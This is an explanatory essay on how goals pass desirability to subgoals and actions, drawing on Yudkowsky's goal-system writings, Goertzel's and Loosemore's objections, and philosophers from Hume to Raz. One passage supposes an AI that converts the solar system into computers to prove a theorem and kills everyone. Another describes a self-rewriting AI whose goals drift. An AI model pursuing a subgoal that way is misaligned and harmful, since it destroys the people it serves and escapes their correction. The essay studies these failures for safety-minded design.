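# How Goals Pass Desirability to Subgoals and Actions, and What Desirability Is

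## The question and the terms it needs

A goal system is the part of an agent that determines what the agent tries to bring about, and therefore what it does. An agent can't directly bring about most of what it wants, so it must come to want intermediate things that lead there, until it reaches an action it can simply take. Philosophers discuss this as the relation of ends to means, decision theorists treat it with expected utilities, psychologists study it in rats pressing levers, and AI researchers build it into programs that plan. They all face the questions of how wanting passes from the distant goal to the nearer one, and what exactly is passed.

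Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, raised both puzzles with an example about his own writing. He was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and wrote the text as a chapter for a book on general AI. He wants his writing to be good, but he cannot set a paragraph's quality to Shakespeare's level the way he can choose to type "H". He can aim for properties of his sentences, such as correct spelling and the absence of needless words, and choose keys that produce them, so his desire for quality has to carry over to his keystrokes.

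A writer uses subgoals such as correct spelling and cutting needless words because there are too many possible paragraphs to imagine them all and pick the best. A paragraph of 500 characters, using only lower-case letters and spaces, can take 27^500 forms, a number with 716 digits. Yudkowsky distinguishes choosing among known actions from inventing new ones. An agent with twenty possible actions can predict the result of each and pick the best. An agent with too many possible actions to list has to invent one, and the simplest way is to reason backward from the wanted result, asking at each point what would cause it. He allows for other ways, such as making small changes and noticing which of them bring the result closer to the target, as writers often do when revising a draft.

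### Goals, subgoals and actions

A *goal* is a state of the world, or a describable set of states, that an agent acts to bring about. It is nearly always a set, since a great many different paragraphs would count as well written. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an earlier and much longer text on how to design a benevolent AI, uses the word both for the state and for the agent's mental image of it. The state is the more convenient sense, because two agents with quite different images in their heads can then share a goal. (Contributors to a forum discussion, *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, report that Yudkowsky regards the 2001 text as obsolete, though some of his colleagues still found points in it that he had made nowhere else. Its basic vocabulary does not depend on the design it proposes.)

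Suppose the writer wants good writing for its own sake. Good writing then has *intrinsic utility*, the part of a state's desirability that does not depend on what the state leads to. A goal with intrinsic utility is a *final goal*, which Yudkowsky calls a "supergoal". Correct spelling is a *subgoal* because the writer wants it only as a way to produce good writing. If he became convinced that spelling made no difference to quality, he would have no reason to look up spellings. A writer who also enjoys a correctly spelled page for its own sake has two final goals, one of which serves the other.

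A *parent goal* is an end, and a *child goal* is a means to it. A goal is a parent or a child only in relation to another goal, so the same goal can be both. For example, correct spelling is a child of good writing and a parent of getting the "i" before the "e" in "believe". In a longer example from Yudkowsky, opening the car door serves getting into the car, which serves driving to work, which serves doing the job, which serves making money. He stops there, though for most people making money serves further goals. A goal can also have more than one parent. Cutting needless words may both improve an article and bring it under the editor's word limit, and it would still serve one of those goals if the other no longer mattered.

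Pei Wang, an AI researcher who works on a different kind of system, uses the same family words in *A General Theory of Intelligence*. The tasks derived from a task are its children, and one can trace any derived task back through its ancestors to original tasks that the system did not derive. Any system that derives new goals from old ones needs some way to track which came from which and where the series begins.

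*Inheritance* is the passing of desirability from a parent to a child along a link that the agent believes exists. Desirability passes even if the belief is false. For example, a writer who thinks that long words make good prose will find long words desirable, even though they make his prose worse.

The chain ends in *primitive actions*, which the agent can carry out without further planning. A keystroke is a primitive action for a practised typist. His brain does a great deal of work to move the finger, but none of that work is deliberation. Yudkowsky points out that for a beginner hunting for the "H", striking the key may itself be a goal. Whether an action is primitive therefore depends on the agent's skills as well as the task.

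### What a step is worth

*Desirability* is the quantity by which an agent ranks states and actions when it chooses. The classical rule for calculating it, which Yudkowsky adopts, takes the intrinsic utility of the thing itself and adds the intrinsic utility of everything it may lead to, each multiplied by the probability that it will follow:

desirability of X = U(X) + Σ P(Y follows from X) × U(Y)

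U is intrinsic utility, P is the agent's estimate of a probability, and the sum runs over all later events Y, near and remote.

In an example with invented numbers, good writing is worth 10 to the writer. He is deciding whether to spend the evening cutting needless words, which he finds tedious, so the work has an intrinsic utility of −1. He thinks the article has a 60 per cent chance of being well written if he makes the cuts and a 35 per cent chance if he does not. The desirability of cutting is then −1 + 0.6 × 10 = 5, and the desirability of not cutting is 0.35 × 10 = 3.5. The *net desirability* of an action is the desirability of doing it minus the desirability of not doing it. For cutting, this is 1.5, so he makes the cuts.

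Because concise prose is a subgoal, its intrinsic utility is zero and it adds no value of its own to the sum. It matters only because it raises the chance of good writing from 35 to 60 per cent. If the writer gave conciseness a value for leading to good writing, and then added that to the value of good writing itself, he would count the same value twice.

Now suppose that the magazine has a competent editor who will make the same cuts anyway. The article then has a 60 per cent chance of turning out well whatever the writer does, so the net desirability of an evening's cutting falls to 5 − 6 = −1. The writer values good writing as much as before, and cutting would still be followed by good writing six times in ten, but it no longer makes good writing more likely. This is why a choice requires subtracting the desirability of not acting. In Yudkowsky's terms, if doing a thing and not doing it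 both lead to the same end, neither inherits any net desirability from that end.

The figure of 10 is somewhat doubtful because, as Yudkowsky concedes in an endnote, writing quality is not really a single quantity. It summarizes many separate impressions, and although some texts are plainly better than others, that doesn't mean all texts can be ranked. The same doubt applies to desirability in general. A sum like the one above requires everything the agent cares about to fit on one scale. The calculation can't show whether agents actually have such a scale, whether rationality requires one, or whether it is assumed for ease of arithmetic.

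### Thermostats and minds

A thermostat that turns on the cooling at 74 degrees and the heating at 72 keeps a room at about 73. It brings the room to that temperature from many starting points, heating or cooling as needed. Yudkowsky calls this *goal-oriented behaviour*, meaning behaviour that steers some part of the world toward one describable set of states. The program needs only the numbers 72 and 74 and an instruction for each, and the number 73 may not appear in it. A slightly better program stores 73 as a target and looks it up, so that anyone can change the target without rewriting the rest. Even this program contains no prediction that heating will warm the room.

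*Goal-oriented cognition* requires that prediction. An agent capable of it represents both the current state and the state it wants, and it picks an action because it predicts that the action will lead from the first to the second. What the agent does therefore depends on its beliefs as well as its wants. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet, so it sets the sponge on fire. If it then learns what fire does, it will use water instead, though its final goal will not have changed. A thermostat has no beliefs to revise. If an electrician crosses its wires so that the heating switch starts the cooler, it will keep chilling a cold room.

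The difference can be hard to see from outside. Yudkowsky describes an imaginary machine that adds to the numbers it meets. It adds 5 to 62, 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, and an observer reasonably concludes that it is aiming at 67 and subtracting each number from 67 to find what to add. Then it meets 61 and adds 8, which makes 69. The machine had been using a separate reflex for each familiar number, without ever subtracting. Natural selection had put each reflex there because 67 was good for survival, but the machine had no suitable reflex yet for 61.

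The human sex drive is a similar case. If we describe evolution as though it had purposes, the sex drive is a child goal of reproduction, and over many generations that description works fairly well. But Yudkowsky argues that the sex drive has no such parent in an individual's mind, which is why people use contraception. If the sex drive inherited its desirability from reproduction, contraception would remove most of that desirability. An observer can therefore describe a link between end and means that doesn't exist in the agent. To show that desirability passes from one thing to another within an agent, we have to show that the agent's desire for the second depends on its desire for the first.

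### The open problem

After saying that child goals inherit desirability from their parents, Yudkowsky asks, "But what are goals? What is desirability?" He says he has so far relied on an intuitive definition of both, which often suffices for describing how the goal system interacts with other systems but does not describe the goal system itself.

In his earlier glossary, Yudkowsky explains desirability intuitively as how much a mind wants to achieve a state, whether for its own sake or as a means. He explains a goal as a state of the world marked as desirable. These explanations are circular, since a goal is what the mind marks as desirable, and what is desirable is what the mind wants to achieve. An engineer can still design the rest of the mind without first settling what desirability is. He can specify that perception should pay attention to whatever bears on the current goals, that planning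 should reason backward from them, and that the motor system should carry out the most desirable action.

The word "marked" needs explaining. In the better thermostat, the number 73 sits in a variable that a programmer has named "target temperature". The name only helps the programmer. If the programmer changed it to "last Tuesday's rainfall", the room would stay at 73 degrees, because the rest of the program would use the number as before. This suggests that a representation is a goal because of the role it plays in producing action. On other accounts, desirability is a feeling, a judgement that something is good, or just a pattern in what the agent chooses.

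Yudkowsky's partial answer is that desirability should behave exactly like the property of being predicted to lead to intrinsic utility. If that is right, it explains why spelling and keystrokes are desirable. It doesn't explain what it means for good writing to have intrinsic utility. Yudkowsky sets that question aside, assumes the system already has values of some kind, and asks how desirability passes from those values to its actions.

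This raises three questions. The first is how a goal passes desirability to subgoals and actions. This includes why spelling becomes desirable but the colour of the writer's desk does not, how much desirability is passed on, and whether it fades when the link to the goal breaks. The second is what desirability is. The third is how much anyone can establish about a goal system without knowing what desirability is. For example, an editor can tell from a stack of corrected drafts that a writer cares about concision without having any view on what caring is.

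Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. A mathematical proof about how values must pass from ends to means holds for anything that meets its assumptions, so it leaves open whether the values are feelings in an animal or numbers in a computer. An experimenter who spoils a reward and then watches whether a rat still works for it can learn whether the rat's wanting depended on the reward, but not what the wanting consists of. Learning that requires either an argument about what "desirability" means or a study of the mechanism, and studying the mechanism doesn't help until someone has decided what in it would count as desirability.

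## A proposed design: desirability as a prediction

Yudkowsky treats inheritance as prediction. An agent should want a step to the degree that it expects the step to lead to intrinsic utility. In 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that desirability simply means "leads-to-supergoal-ness". In 2002, Yudkowsky claimed only that desirability should behave exactly like a prediction of intrinsic utility. This weaker claim is easier to defend. It allows desirability to be a feeling or a number in a computer, as long as it rises and falls with the prediction.

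Taken literally, neither wording covers a final goal. A writer may want good writing for its own sake, even if it doesn't lead to anything else they want. The formula in the previous section covers this case with a separate term, U(X).

### Passing value back along a chain

Suppose a man buys flour to bake bread, and bakes bread to eat it. Eating the bread is worth 10 to him, buying and baking are worth nothing in themselves, and each step is certain to lead to the next. The formula gives 0 + 10 = 10 for baking. For buying flour, it adds 0 for the purchase, 0 for the baking and 10 for the eating, which is also 10.

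To find the desirability of a step, an agent should add up the intrinsic utilities of the later steps, not their desirabilities. If it added desirabilities, and baking and eating each had a desirability of 10, buying flour would appear to be worth 20. Working to earn money for the flour would come to 40, and the figure would double with every further step back. The agent would then prefer the most roundabout route to its bread. More generally, *terminal vs instrumental*, a page on the forum LessWrong, explains that the instrumental value of an event depends on its future, so a sum of all the instrumental values in a web of events may count the same value several times.

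There is a legitimate shortcut, which is to look only at the next step and multiply its desirability by the probability of reaching it. Buying flour is certain to lead to baking, and baking has a desirability of 10, so buying flour gets 10. This works as long as the next step leads onward equally well however the agent got there, and as long as nothing before the end has a value of its own. (The value function of reinforcement learning extends the same idea, as "Theorems on passing value to subgoals" explains.)

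Yudkowsky used the shortcut in a worked example in 2001. An agent is choosing whether to bring about an event A. Doing so has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing so 8.94, so the net desirability of A is 14.81. Another event, E, has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, so E becomes a child goal of A and inherits 83 per cent of 14.81, or 12.29.

The agent then comes to value one of A's results less. The desirability of A falls to 19, its net desirability to 10.06, and the desirability of E to 8.35. E is still just as likely to lead to A, so it has lost value only because A has. A's desirability fell by a fifth, but E's fell by nearly a third, because the 8.94 that the agent would get without A hasn't changed.

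Yudkowsky adds the condition "all else being equal", which matters because the figure of 12.29 assumes that A won't happen without E. If A had a 50% chance of happening without E, E would raise its probability by only 33 percentage points and would inherit a desirability of only 4.89. Yudkowsky doesn't think that minds need this much precision. People use rough feelings of how likely and how desirable something is, and he sees no obvious way that tracking desirability to nineteen decimal places would make a machine more intelligent.

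### Where inheritance breaks off

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky's later essay on the same subject, from 2007, notes that most ways of getting into a car are a good start to driving to the shop, but tearing off the door with a steam shovel is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the shop is worth 10 and that nine in ten instances of getting into the car lead there. Getting into the car then has a desirability of 9. Using the steam shovel always gets the driver into the car, so the shortcut gives it the full 9. But if no car reaches the shop after a steam shovel has opened it, using the steam shovel should inherit no desirability, even ignoring the cost of the car.

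Even if C always produces B, and B usually produces A, C may never produce A. Yudkowsky argues that the inheritance of desirability fails exactly where the prediction fails. An agent that notices the exception can narrow its subgoal from "get into the car" to "get into the car and leave it in working order". He calls such refinements "descriptive constraints".

Sometimes every step goes as planned but a side effect ruins the result. Suppose a beekeeper wants clover because her bees make honey from it, and wants to kill the thistles to make room for the clover. A weedkiller would kill the thistles, but it would also kill the bees. She would miss the problem if she asked only whether the weedkiller leads to clover, because the clover would still spread, with no bees to make honey from it. In a milder version, the bees survive, but the weedkiller gets into a neighbour's well and does more harm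 than the honey is worth. Yudkowsky calls both cases "distant entanglements".

An action also inherits no desirability from an end that will come about anyway, as with the writer whose editor would have made the same cuts. Planning differs from prediction in this respect. Suppose a gardener learns that her beans will get enough water if she uses the hose, and enough rain if she doesn't. She can now be more confident that the beans will get water, but she has no reason to use the hose.

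Planning also requires knowing what causes an outcome, while a sign of the outcome can be enough to predict it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an AI left alone overnight in a room with a camera, a microphone and a monitor that it controls. Its goal is a loud noise, which is worth 100. During a thunderstorm it finds that flashes of light come between one and thirty seconds before loud noises, and that after brighter flashes the noises are louder and come sooner. It knows nothing about lightning, but it knows that it can make a small flash with the monitor.

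The AI gives an 80 per cent probability to the hypothesis that flashes cause noises. If the hypothesis is true, the AI expects a flash to cause a noise 95 per cent of the time. Flashing the monitor lowers desirability by 1, and there is a 1 per cent chance of a real lightning bolt at the same moment. Flashing has a desirability of 75.19 and not flashing has 0.95, so the net desirability of flashing is 74.24 and the AI flashes the monitor.

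There is no noise. Silence had only a 5 per cent chance if the hypothesis was true but was practically certain if it was false, so the probability of the hypothesis drops from 80 to about 17 per cent. The net desirability of flashing drops to about 14.7, which is still above zero, so the AI tries again. After a second silence, the probability is about 1 per cent and the net desirability is slightly below zero, so the AI gives up.

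Lightning causes both the flash and the thunder, so a flash is a good sign of thunder but does nothing to produce it. Yudkowsky points out that acting on a belief about causes tests it better than watching does, because an agent that makes its own flash is unlikely to set off the hidden cause as well. He also points out that the AI stopped without any equivalent of pain or frustration. It only had to revise a belief. He contrasts it with an associative goal system, in which desirability spreads to whatever resembles or accompanies a desirable thing, and stays there whatever happens. Such a system would become fond of flashes and keep flashing the monitor in silence. (Some decision theorists hold that an act's value as evidence should count too, a dispute that belongs to "What the axioms of decision theory say desirability is".)

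### Subgoals as stored results

An agent with unlimited computing power would not need subgoals. It could predict everything that would follow from each possible action, add up the intrinsic utilities and choose the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky describes subgoals as stored intermediate results, which save a limited agent from working out the whole chain again for every decision. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion in 1997. Winning is the only final goal in chess, but even a program that examined a billion moves a second could not follow every position to a win or a loss. Deep Blue therefore had to count pieces and evaluate positions, although capturing a bishop has no value in itself.

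*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* makes the same point with a decision system that has only four parts: a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a utility for each outcome, and a probability for each outcome given each action. Suppose a man's sister has pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0. She has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with penicillin and 30 per cent without it, so giving her penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and not giving it 0.3. The system correctly chooses penicillin without containing any subgoal, such as getting penicillin into her blood. It needs subgoals only when it has to work out those probabilities by tracing causes. It can then save effort by finding a state that tends to lead to the outcome, no matter how that state is reached.

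The 2007 essay also distinguishes the utility of outcomes from the expected utility of actions more sharply than the 2002 formula, which adds a thing's own utility and the utility of its consequences into one quantity. Yudkowsky compares confusing the two to treating wind speed and temperature as the same thing because both are numbers. In the essay's version, the agent calculates the value of the means from its utilities for outcomes and its beliefs about what leads to what. Nothing literally passes from the end to the means, so "inheritance" is a convenient name for this calculation.

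Some stored results apply to many plans. For example, someone who always leaves for the airport half an hour early will waste the half-hour on most trips. Yudkowsky gives two reasons to do it anyway. The traveller can't think of everything that might cause a delay, such as twisting an ankle in the terminal, and missing the flight is much worse than waiting. If a missed flight is as bad as fifty wasted half-hours, leaving early is worthwhile as long as it prevents a missed flight on more than one trip in fifty. The traveller doesn't need to repeat this reasoning before every trip. Someone who has learned that a margin for error helps most plans can recognize such a margin in a new plan and value it at once.

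An AI can keep a subgoal like this through a long run of failures. Suppose that programmers tell an AI that curiosity leads to a very valuable discovery about once in a thousand tries, and the AI is 98 per cent sure of this. After 1,694 tries without a discovery, it would still be 90 per cent sure. Its confidence would fall to 10 per cent only after 6,086 failures. Someone who watched it for the first thousand tries could easily conclude that it valued curiosity for its own sake.

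Promises fit the model less well. Yudkowsky suggests that the resolve a person gains from swearing an unconditional oath may outweigh the loss on the rare occasion when breaking it would make sense. But knowing they would break the oath under enough pressure weakens that resolve, so the oath works best if the person stops thinking of it as a means. Yudkowsky concedes that the human mind may not store such rules as subgoals, even where a theorist would classify them that way, and he doubts that the trick would carry over fully to AIs.

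### A goal system made of beliefs

Yudkowsky calls a goal system "cleanly causal" if one can describe it using only decisions, final goals and beliefs. A subgoal is then just a belief that one event leads to another. He proposed this design for an AI whose only final goal would be "Friendliness", meaning roughly that it would benefit people and not harm them. The AI would want to improve itself only because a more capable version could do more for people. It would never have to choose between Friendliness and self-improvement, because an improvement that made it less Friendly would not be desirable.

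If subgoals are beliefs, programmers can add one by telling the AI a fact. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI assigns a probability of only 10 per cent to the claim that curiosity leads to discoveries. It also believes that its programmers would almost never make the claim if it were false. When a programmer makes the claim, the probability rises to 99.9 per cent, and the AI has a new subgoal. Yudkowsky warns programmers not to give the AI a final goal that is only a subgoal for them.

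Yudkowsky argued for this design but did not build or test it, and he admits that he made up the probabilities in the curiosity example. He also made three claims "as a challenge" to his readers, without proofs or measurements: that a cleanly causal system naturally produces useful behaviour that takes special effort to get from an associative system, that it can do anything an associative system can do, and that it needs hardly any more computing, with a well-designed one never more than 1 per cent slower.

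This kind of reasoning can show that the parts of a design are consistent and that certain behaviour follows from them. For example, anyone can check from the arithmetic that the AI would stop flashing the monitor after two tries. Such reasoning can't show that a capable mind could run on these principles, or that any animal or person does. It also can't show where intrinsic utility comes from, because the design starts with a final goal.

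Yudkowsky reportedly came to regard the 2001 text as obsolete, but in 2007 he still held that once an agent's final goals are fixed, the value of any means depends entirely on what the agent believes that means will lead to. He was less confident that people work this way. He thought the human mind mixes means and ends, and probably doesn't store a full record of how it acquired its values. A person may therefore have to work out by trial and error which of their values depend on others.

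### When a means displaces its end

Yudkowsky uses the term "subgoal stomp" for cases where a subgoal seems to work against the goal it serves. In his example, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. To get more computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, which kills everyone, including the person who asked for the proof.

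A cleanly causal system should reject this plan, because a subgoal that destroys its own purpose inherits no desirability from it. But the AI might not look far enough ahead. It can't check every consequence of every action, so it has to judge which actions need more thought. For example, it should think further about dropping a refrigerator out of a third-storey window, but not about opening a bottle of Coke. If it misjudges, it may destroy something it still values. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI build a plan with rules that take little computation, then check the finished plan against the final goal before acting.

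The same disaster could happen if the programmers made the proof a final goal. They want the proof for some further reason and would not sacrifice six billion lives for it, but the only goal they gave the AI is to find a proof. Yudkowsky also counts this as a subgoal stomp, although no subgoal has displaced a final goal inside the AI. The AI is pursuing its final goal, and the goal it violates exists only in the programmers' minds, so better checking by the AI would not help.

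Stored results can also go out of date. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who asks an AI for the time over eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53 in the evening. The AI learns to start its answer with "six", so when the programmer asks at 7:13, it answers 6:13. One remedy is to record the reason for each shortcut, so that the system can cancel the shortcut when the reason no longer holds. Yudkowsky expects such mistakes to become rarer as an AI becomes more intelligent, and expects harmless ones to appear long before catastrophic ones. He was predicting the behaviour of systems that nobody had built, and assuming that the AI would continue to regard such habits as errors.

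He also considers what an AI whose only goal is a single achievement would do after reaching it. Every action would then have zero desirability, so the AI might do nothing or act at random. It might also keep pursuing some old subgoal because the process that should have cancelled it had stopped working.

*Lost Purposes*, another 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, contrasts individuals with organisations. Someone who learns that the supermarket has no chocolate doesn't keep opening and closing the car door, but a Soviet shoe factory exceeded its quota by making lots of tiny shoes. Yudkowsky argues that organisations can reward only what they can measure today, so they pay for intermediate steps rather than distant results. Someone paid each time they opened a car door wouldn't care whether the driver ever reached the supermarket.

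The person opening the door may still have a clean goal system. Opening the door is desirable because it brings in money, and the person would stop if the pay stopped. Yudkowsky argues that it would be irrational for a subgoal to become desirable independently of the goal it serves, since there is "no expected utility without utility". But his argument is about a single agent, and the members of an organisation can each act rationally on their own final goals while together failing to serve the organisation's purpose.

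Yudkowsky thinks individuals rarely lose track of plans they made themselves. But he allows that a swordsman who learned his technique from a teacher may not know what a particular parry is for, and so may not notice when it is the wrong move. His evidence is mostly everyday observation. Psychologists have tested whether people and animals keep pursuing a step after its purpose is gone (see "Experiments on animals and people").

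### Goertzel and Loosemore

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, co-edited the book for which Yudkowsky wrote his 2002 chapter. The two disagreed about how to arrange the values of Novamente, an AI system Goertzel was designing. Goertzel (2002) argued that real value systems are only partly hierarchical, because basic values get some of their strength from the values derived from them. For example, someone might come to value honesty more after years of keeping particular promises.

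Yudkowsky describes subgoals as a network in which a child goal can have several parents, not as a strict hierarchy. But all the desirability in his network starts from the final goals, and Goertzel disagrees with him about that. One objection to Goertzel is that passing value back up the network repeats the mistake of counting it twice. Suppose that A is worth 10 in itself and that B is certain to lead to A, so B is worth whatever A is worth. If B then gives half of its value back to A, both values settle at 20, although nothing has become any better. Goertzel could accept the arithmetic and reply that he was describing how minds actually hold their values, and that minds may add incorrectly.

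Goertzel mainly objected to the value Yudkowsky put at the top. He believed that complex minds tend toward what he called a "dual network", in which more abstract ideas control more concrete ones. "Be good to humans" is fairly concrete. He thought an AI that repeatedly rewrote itself would overturn a value system with such a goal at the top, and that broader values, such as creating new patterns, were more likely to last. But how abstract a value is doesn't determine whether it is final. A margin for error is a very abstract idea, and hardly anyone wants one for its own sake, whereas a parent wants a particular child to live and needs no further reason. Goertzel called his view speculative. He said nobody could estimate the chances of a goal being lost like this, and that his intuition was that they were extremely high, while Yudkowsky's was apparently that they were fairly low.

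A more serious difficulty is that the final goal may change. In a mailing-list post, *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) wrote that suitable settings could make Novamente behave roughly like Yudkowsky's hierarchy. But suppose that the AI makes a small mistake while rewriting itself and becomes slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It will use this poorer judgement to guide the next rewrite, and the errors may add up. Goertzel reports Yudkowsky's answer that an AI with Friendliness as its chief goal would choose changes that made it more Friendly, and that an AI intelligent enough to rewrite itself well would make few such errors. Goertzel was not so sure. He argued that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, so the goal could change even if the part of the system that represents it stayed the same. Yudkowsky's rule for inheritance doesn't prevent this,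 because it keeps subgoals and actions in line with the final goal even when that goal has changed.

Goertzel's team also found that it had to give its early prototypes the goal of keeping themselves healthy, so that they would treat running out of memory as bad immediately, without having to work out why. Yudkowsky, whose chapter treats saving memory as a subgoal, could reply that programmers can tell a young AI that saving memory is important, and the AI can store this as a belief until it understands the reason. The two versions would behave much the same at first, but if saving memory stopped being useful, only the AI that held its importance as a belief would have a reason to stop. Goertzel thought that the separate goal might be needed only in the early stages.

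Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, objected to designs he called "goal stacks", in which a program starts with an explicit goal, breaks it into subgoals, and works on whichever subgoal is on top of the stack. He argued that an instruction such as "be kind to people" does nothing until the rest of the system interprets it. In his view, the system's behaviour then depends on that interpretation, and a young AI doesn't yet have the concepts to interpret the instruction well. He preferred to spread motivation over many weak constraints.

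Yudkowsky's 2001 text contains a partial reply. He warned readers not to take the boxes labelled "goal" in his diagrams for data structures, since a goal might be "a complex of memories and abstracted experiences". He also expected a young AI to begin with sketchy concepts and improve them through experience and by asking its programmers about unclear cases. So his design doesn't require the top goal to be a fixed sentence. But if a goal can be a collection of memories, it is harder to tell which parts of the system are its goals. An AI could have equally rich memories of what people like without wanting to give it to them, and the design doesn't explain what makes one collection a goal and the other only a belief.

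## Philosophical arguments about means, ends and the desirable

Yudkowsky's design starts with a final goal and calculates everything else from it. Philosophers have asked whether an agent needs a final goal, whether an end gives its value to whatever leads to it, and what makes anything desirable. They propose a principle, look for a case in which it gives an absurd answer, and then repair or drop the principle.

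### Why something must be desirable on its own account

Yudkowsky's chain of goals ran from a car door to making money and stopped there. The Scottish philosopher David Hume followed a similar chain further in 1751, in the first appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. If a man is asked why he exercises, he will say he wants to stay healthy. If he is asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful, but he can't give a reason for hating pain. He might also say that he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure, but he can't give a reason for wanting pleasure either. Hume concludes that one thing can't always be wanted for the sake of another, so "something must be desirable on its own account".

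Hume takes it as obvious that the chain can't go on for ever, and he doesn't discuss a chain that runs in a circle. The arithmetic in the previous section applies to both kinds of chain. Suppose a man wants health only so that he can work, and wants work only because it pays for his health. If each is certain to lead to the other, health and work have the same value, but the circle doesn't determine whether that value is 0, 10 or 1,000. If each leads to the other only nine times in ten, health must be worth 81 per cent of its own value, which is possible only if that value is 0.

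In an endless chain of goals, too, desirability has to come from something other than the links between them. If each step leads to the next nine times in ten, a goal a hundred steps away passes less than 0.003 per cent of its value to the first step. The first step is then worth practically nothing, unless the later goals are worth more and more without limit.

The argument doesn't show that every chain has the same ultimate end. Both of Hume's chains end in pleasure or pain, but another might end in the welfare of a child. The argument also doesn't establish Hume's further claim that reason can never account for ultimate ends, which "recommend themselves entirely to the sentiments". He argues that we can use reason to work out what an action will lead to, but that we wouldn't care about the means if we didn't care about the end. The last point is hard to dispute. But a man who gives no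 reason beyond pain may stop there because he has judged, correctly, that pain is bad, and this would be a judgement about the end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the philosopher Michael Smith's proposal for how reasoning can produce new ends. On his account, a person's belief that she would want to give money to poor countries if she were rational tends to make her want to give it for its own sake. A follower of Hume can reply that she must already have wanted to do whatever a rational person would do, and that giving money is one way to satisfy that desire. The regress argument doesn't show which of them is right, because both accept that the chain of means and ends stops.

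### Korsgaard's two distinctions

When Hume calls something desirable on its own account, he could mean that people want it for its own sake or that its value lies in the thing itself. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) describes the traditional view, on which these are equivalent because anyone who values a thing as an end is responding to features of that thing alone. In *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), Christine Korsgaard argued that they are different. She distinguished how we value a thing, as an end (*final*) or as a means (*instrumental*), from where its value comes from, the thing itself (*intrinsic*) or some other source (*extrinsic*).

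Her example is a mink coat. Someone who has always wanted one won't exchange it for a plastic parka, even if the parka keeps out the cold better. They may list the coat among the things they hope for in life, with travel and peace of mind, so they value it as an end. But its value doesn't lie in the coat alone. Nobody would have thought of coats if people didn't feel the cold, and a mink coat's value also depends on an economy and on what furs symbolize. The coat is therefore both a final good and an extrinsic one.

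Miles Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that the example fails. If the coat is valuable partly because it keeps people warm, some of its value derives from the value of warmth, and a value that derives from another value isn't final. He thinks the coat has sentimental value instead. His argument is about the coat's actual value, but a description of a goal system is about what a person wants. The argument doesn't show that nobody can want a mink coat for its own sake, and the man with the list evidently does.

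Yudkowsky's "intrinsic utility" measures what Korsgaard calls final value. An agent can give a state intrinsic utility even if the state has no value "in itself", as a miser does with money.

Rae Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the two distinctions but finds them incomplete. Penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone knew what it could do, so instrumental value isn't only a matter of how people value a thing. She also describes a man, Rudolph, who values his wedding ring because of its connection with his marriage. He values the ring for the sake of something else, not for its own sake or as a means.

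The ring is a problem for Yudkowsky's formula. Its value to Rudolph doesn't come from anything it leads to, so under the formula that value must be the ring's own utility. But if Rudolph came to hate his marriage, he would probably stop caring about the ring, just as he would if it were a means. An experimenter who spoiled the marriage and then checked whether Rudolph still cared about the ring would find that one desire depended on the other, and might wrongly conclude that he had expected the ring to bring some benefit.

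Another link of this kind is between a goal and an instance of it. Someone who wants to be civil may hold back from shouting at a drunk outside his window. Keeping quiet is an instance of being civil, not a cause of being civil later, and philosophers call the desire to do it a "realizer desire". A thing can also be good as part of a good whole. In an example from the encyclopedia article *Value and Valuation*, a violin is a means to music, someone enjoys hearing the music for its own sake, and the hearing is also part of a good evening. If "leads to" also covered parts and instances, it would no longer mean a prediction about causes.

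### Whether reasons pass from ends to means

Many philosophers ask what people have *reason* to do, rather than what they want. A reason here is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the person cares about it. A *transmission principle* is a rule by which a reason for an end becomes a reason for a means. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Joseph Raz (2005) defends one that he calls the facilitative principle. Under this principle, when we have a reason to do something and no better reason defeats it, we have reason to follow "any one (but only one)" of the plans that would make it possible.

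Raz needs the words in brackets because most means are sufficient without being necessary. If he has reason to be in Oxford, he can drive, take the train, take the bus or get a lift from a friend. He has reason to do one of these, but no reason to do them all, and he has reason to fill the car with petrol only if he is going to drive. The options may also have their own drawbacks and pleasures, so the reason for each can be stronger or weaker than the reason for being in Oxford.

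This case shows a weakness in net desirability, which compares an action only with what would happen without it. Suppose being in Oxford is worth 10 to a traveller, the train and the bus would each certainly get her there, and she would take either one if she didn't take the other. Taking the train and taking the bus then each have a net desirability of 10 − 10 = 0, even though she would lose 10 by staying at home. To avoid concluding that neither is worth doing, she has to compare all her options, including staying at home, or treat "go by train or bus" as one action, as Raz's wording does. The net desirability of that action is 10.

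Raz also makes the reason for a means depend on whether the means can still lead to the end. If his grandmother is on Easter Island and he has reason to visit her today, he has reason to buy a plane ticket. If the airlines are on strike, he still has reason to visit her but none to buy the ticket. This matches Yudkowsky's rule that a subgoal loses its desirability when it stops leading to the goal.

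Raz's view and Yudkowsky's formula differ over ends that lose out to better ones. Suppose three films are worth seeing, there is time for only one, and films A and B are both better than C. Raz holds that we have no reason to buy a ticket for C, because the reasons to see the better films defeat the reason to see it. On Yudkowsky's formula, a ticket for C inherits some desirability from C, though less than the other tickets inherit. Both views lead to the same choice as long as A and B are available. If they might sell out, the ticket for C has value as insurance on the formula. Raz doesn't deny that this could be a reason to buy it, but he sets aside reasons that come from uncertainty.

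A necessary means can be useless on its own. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) invented Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review. Accepting is a necessary means to writing it, so if he ought to write it, it seems he ought to accept. But if he accepts, he will put the work off and never write the review, whereas if he declines, someone else will write a decent one.

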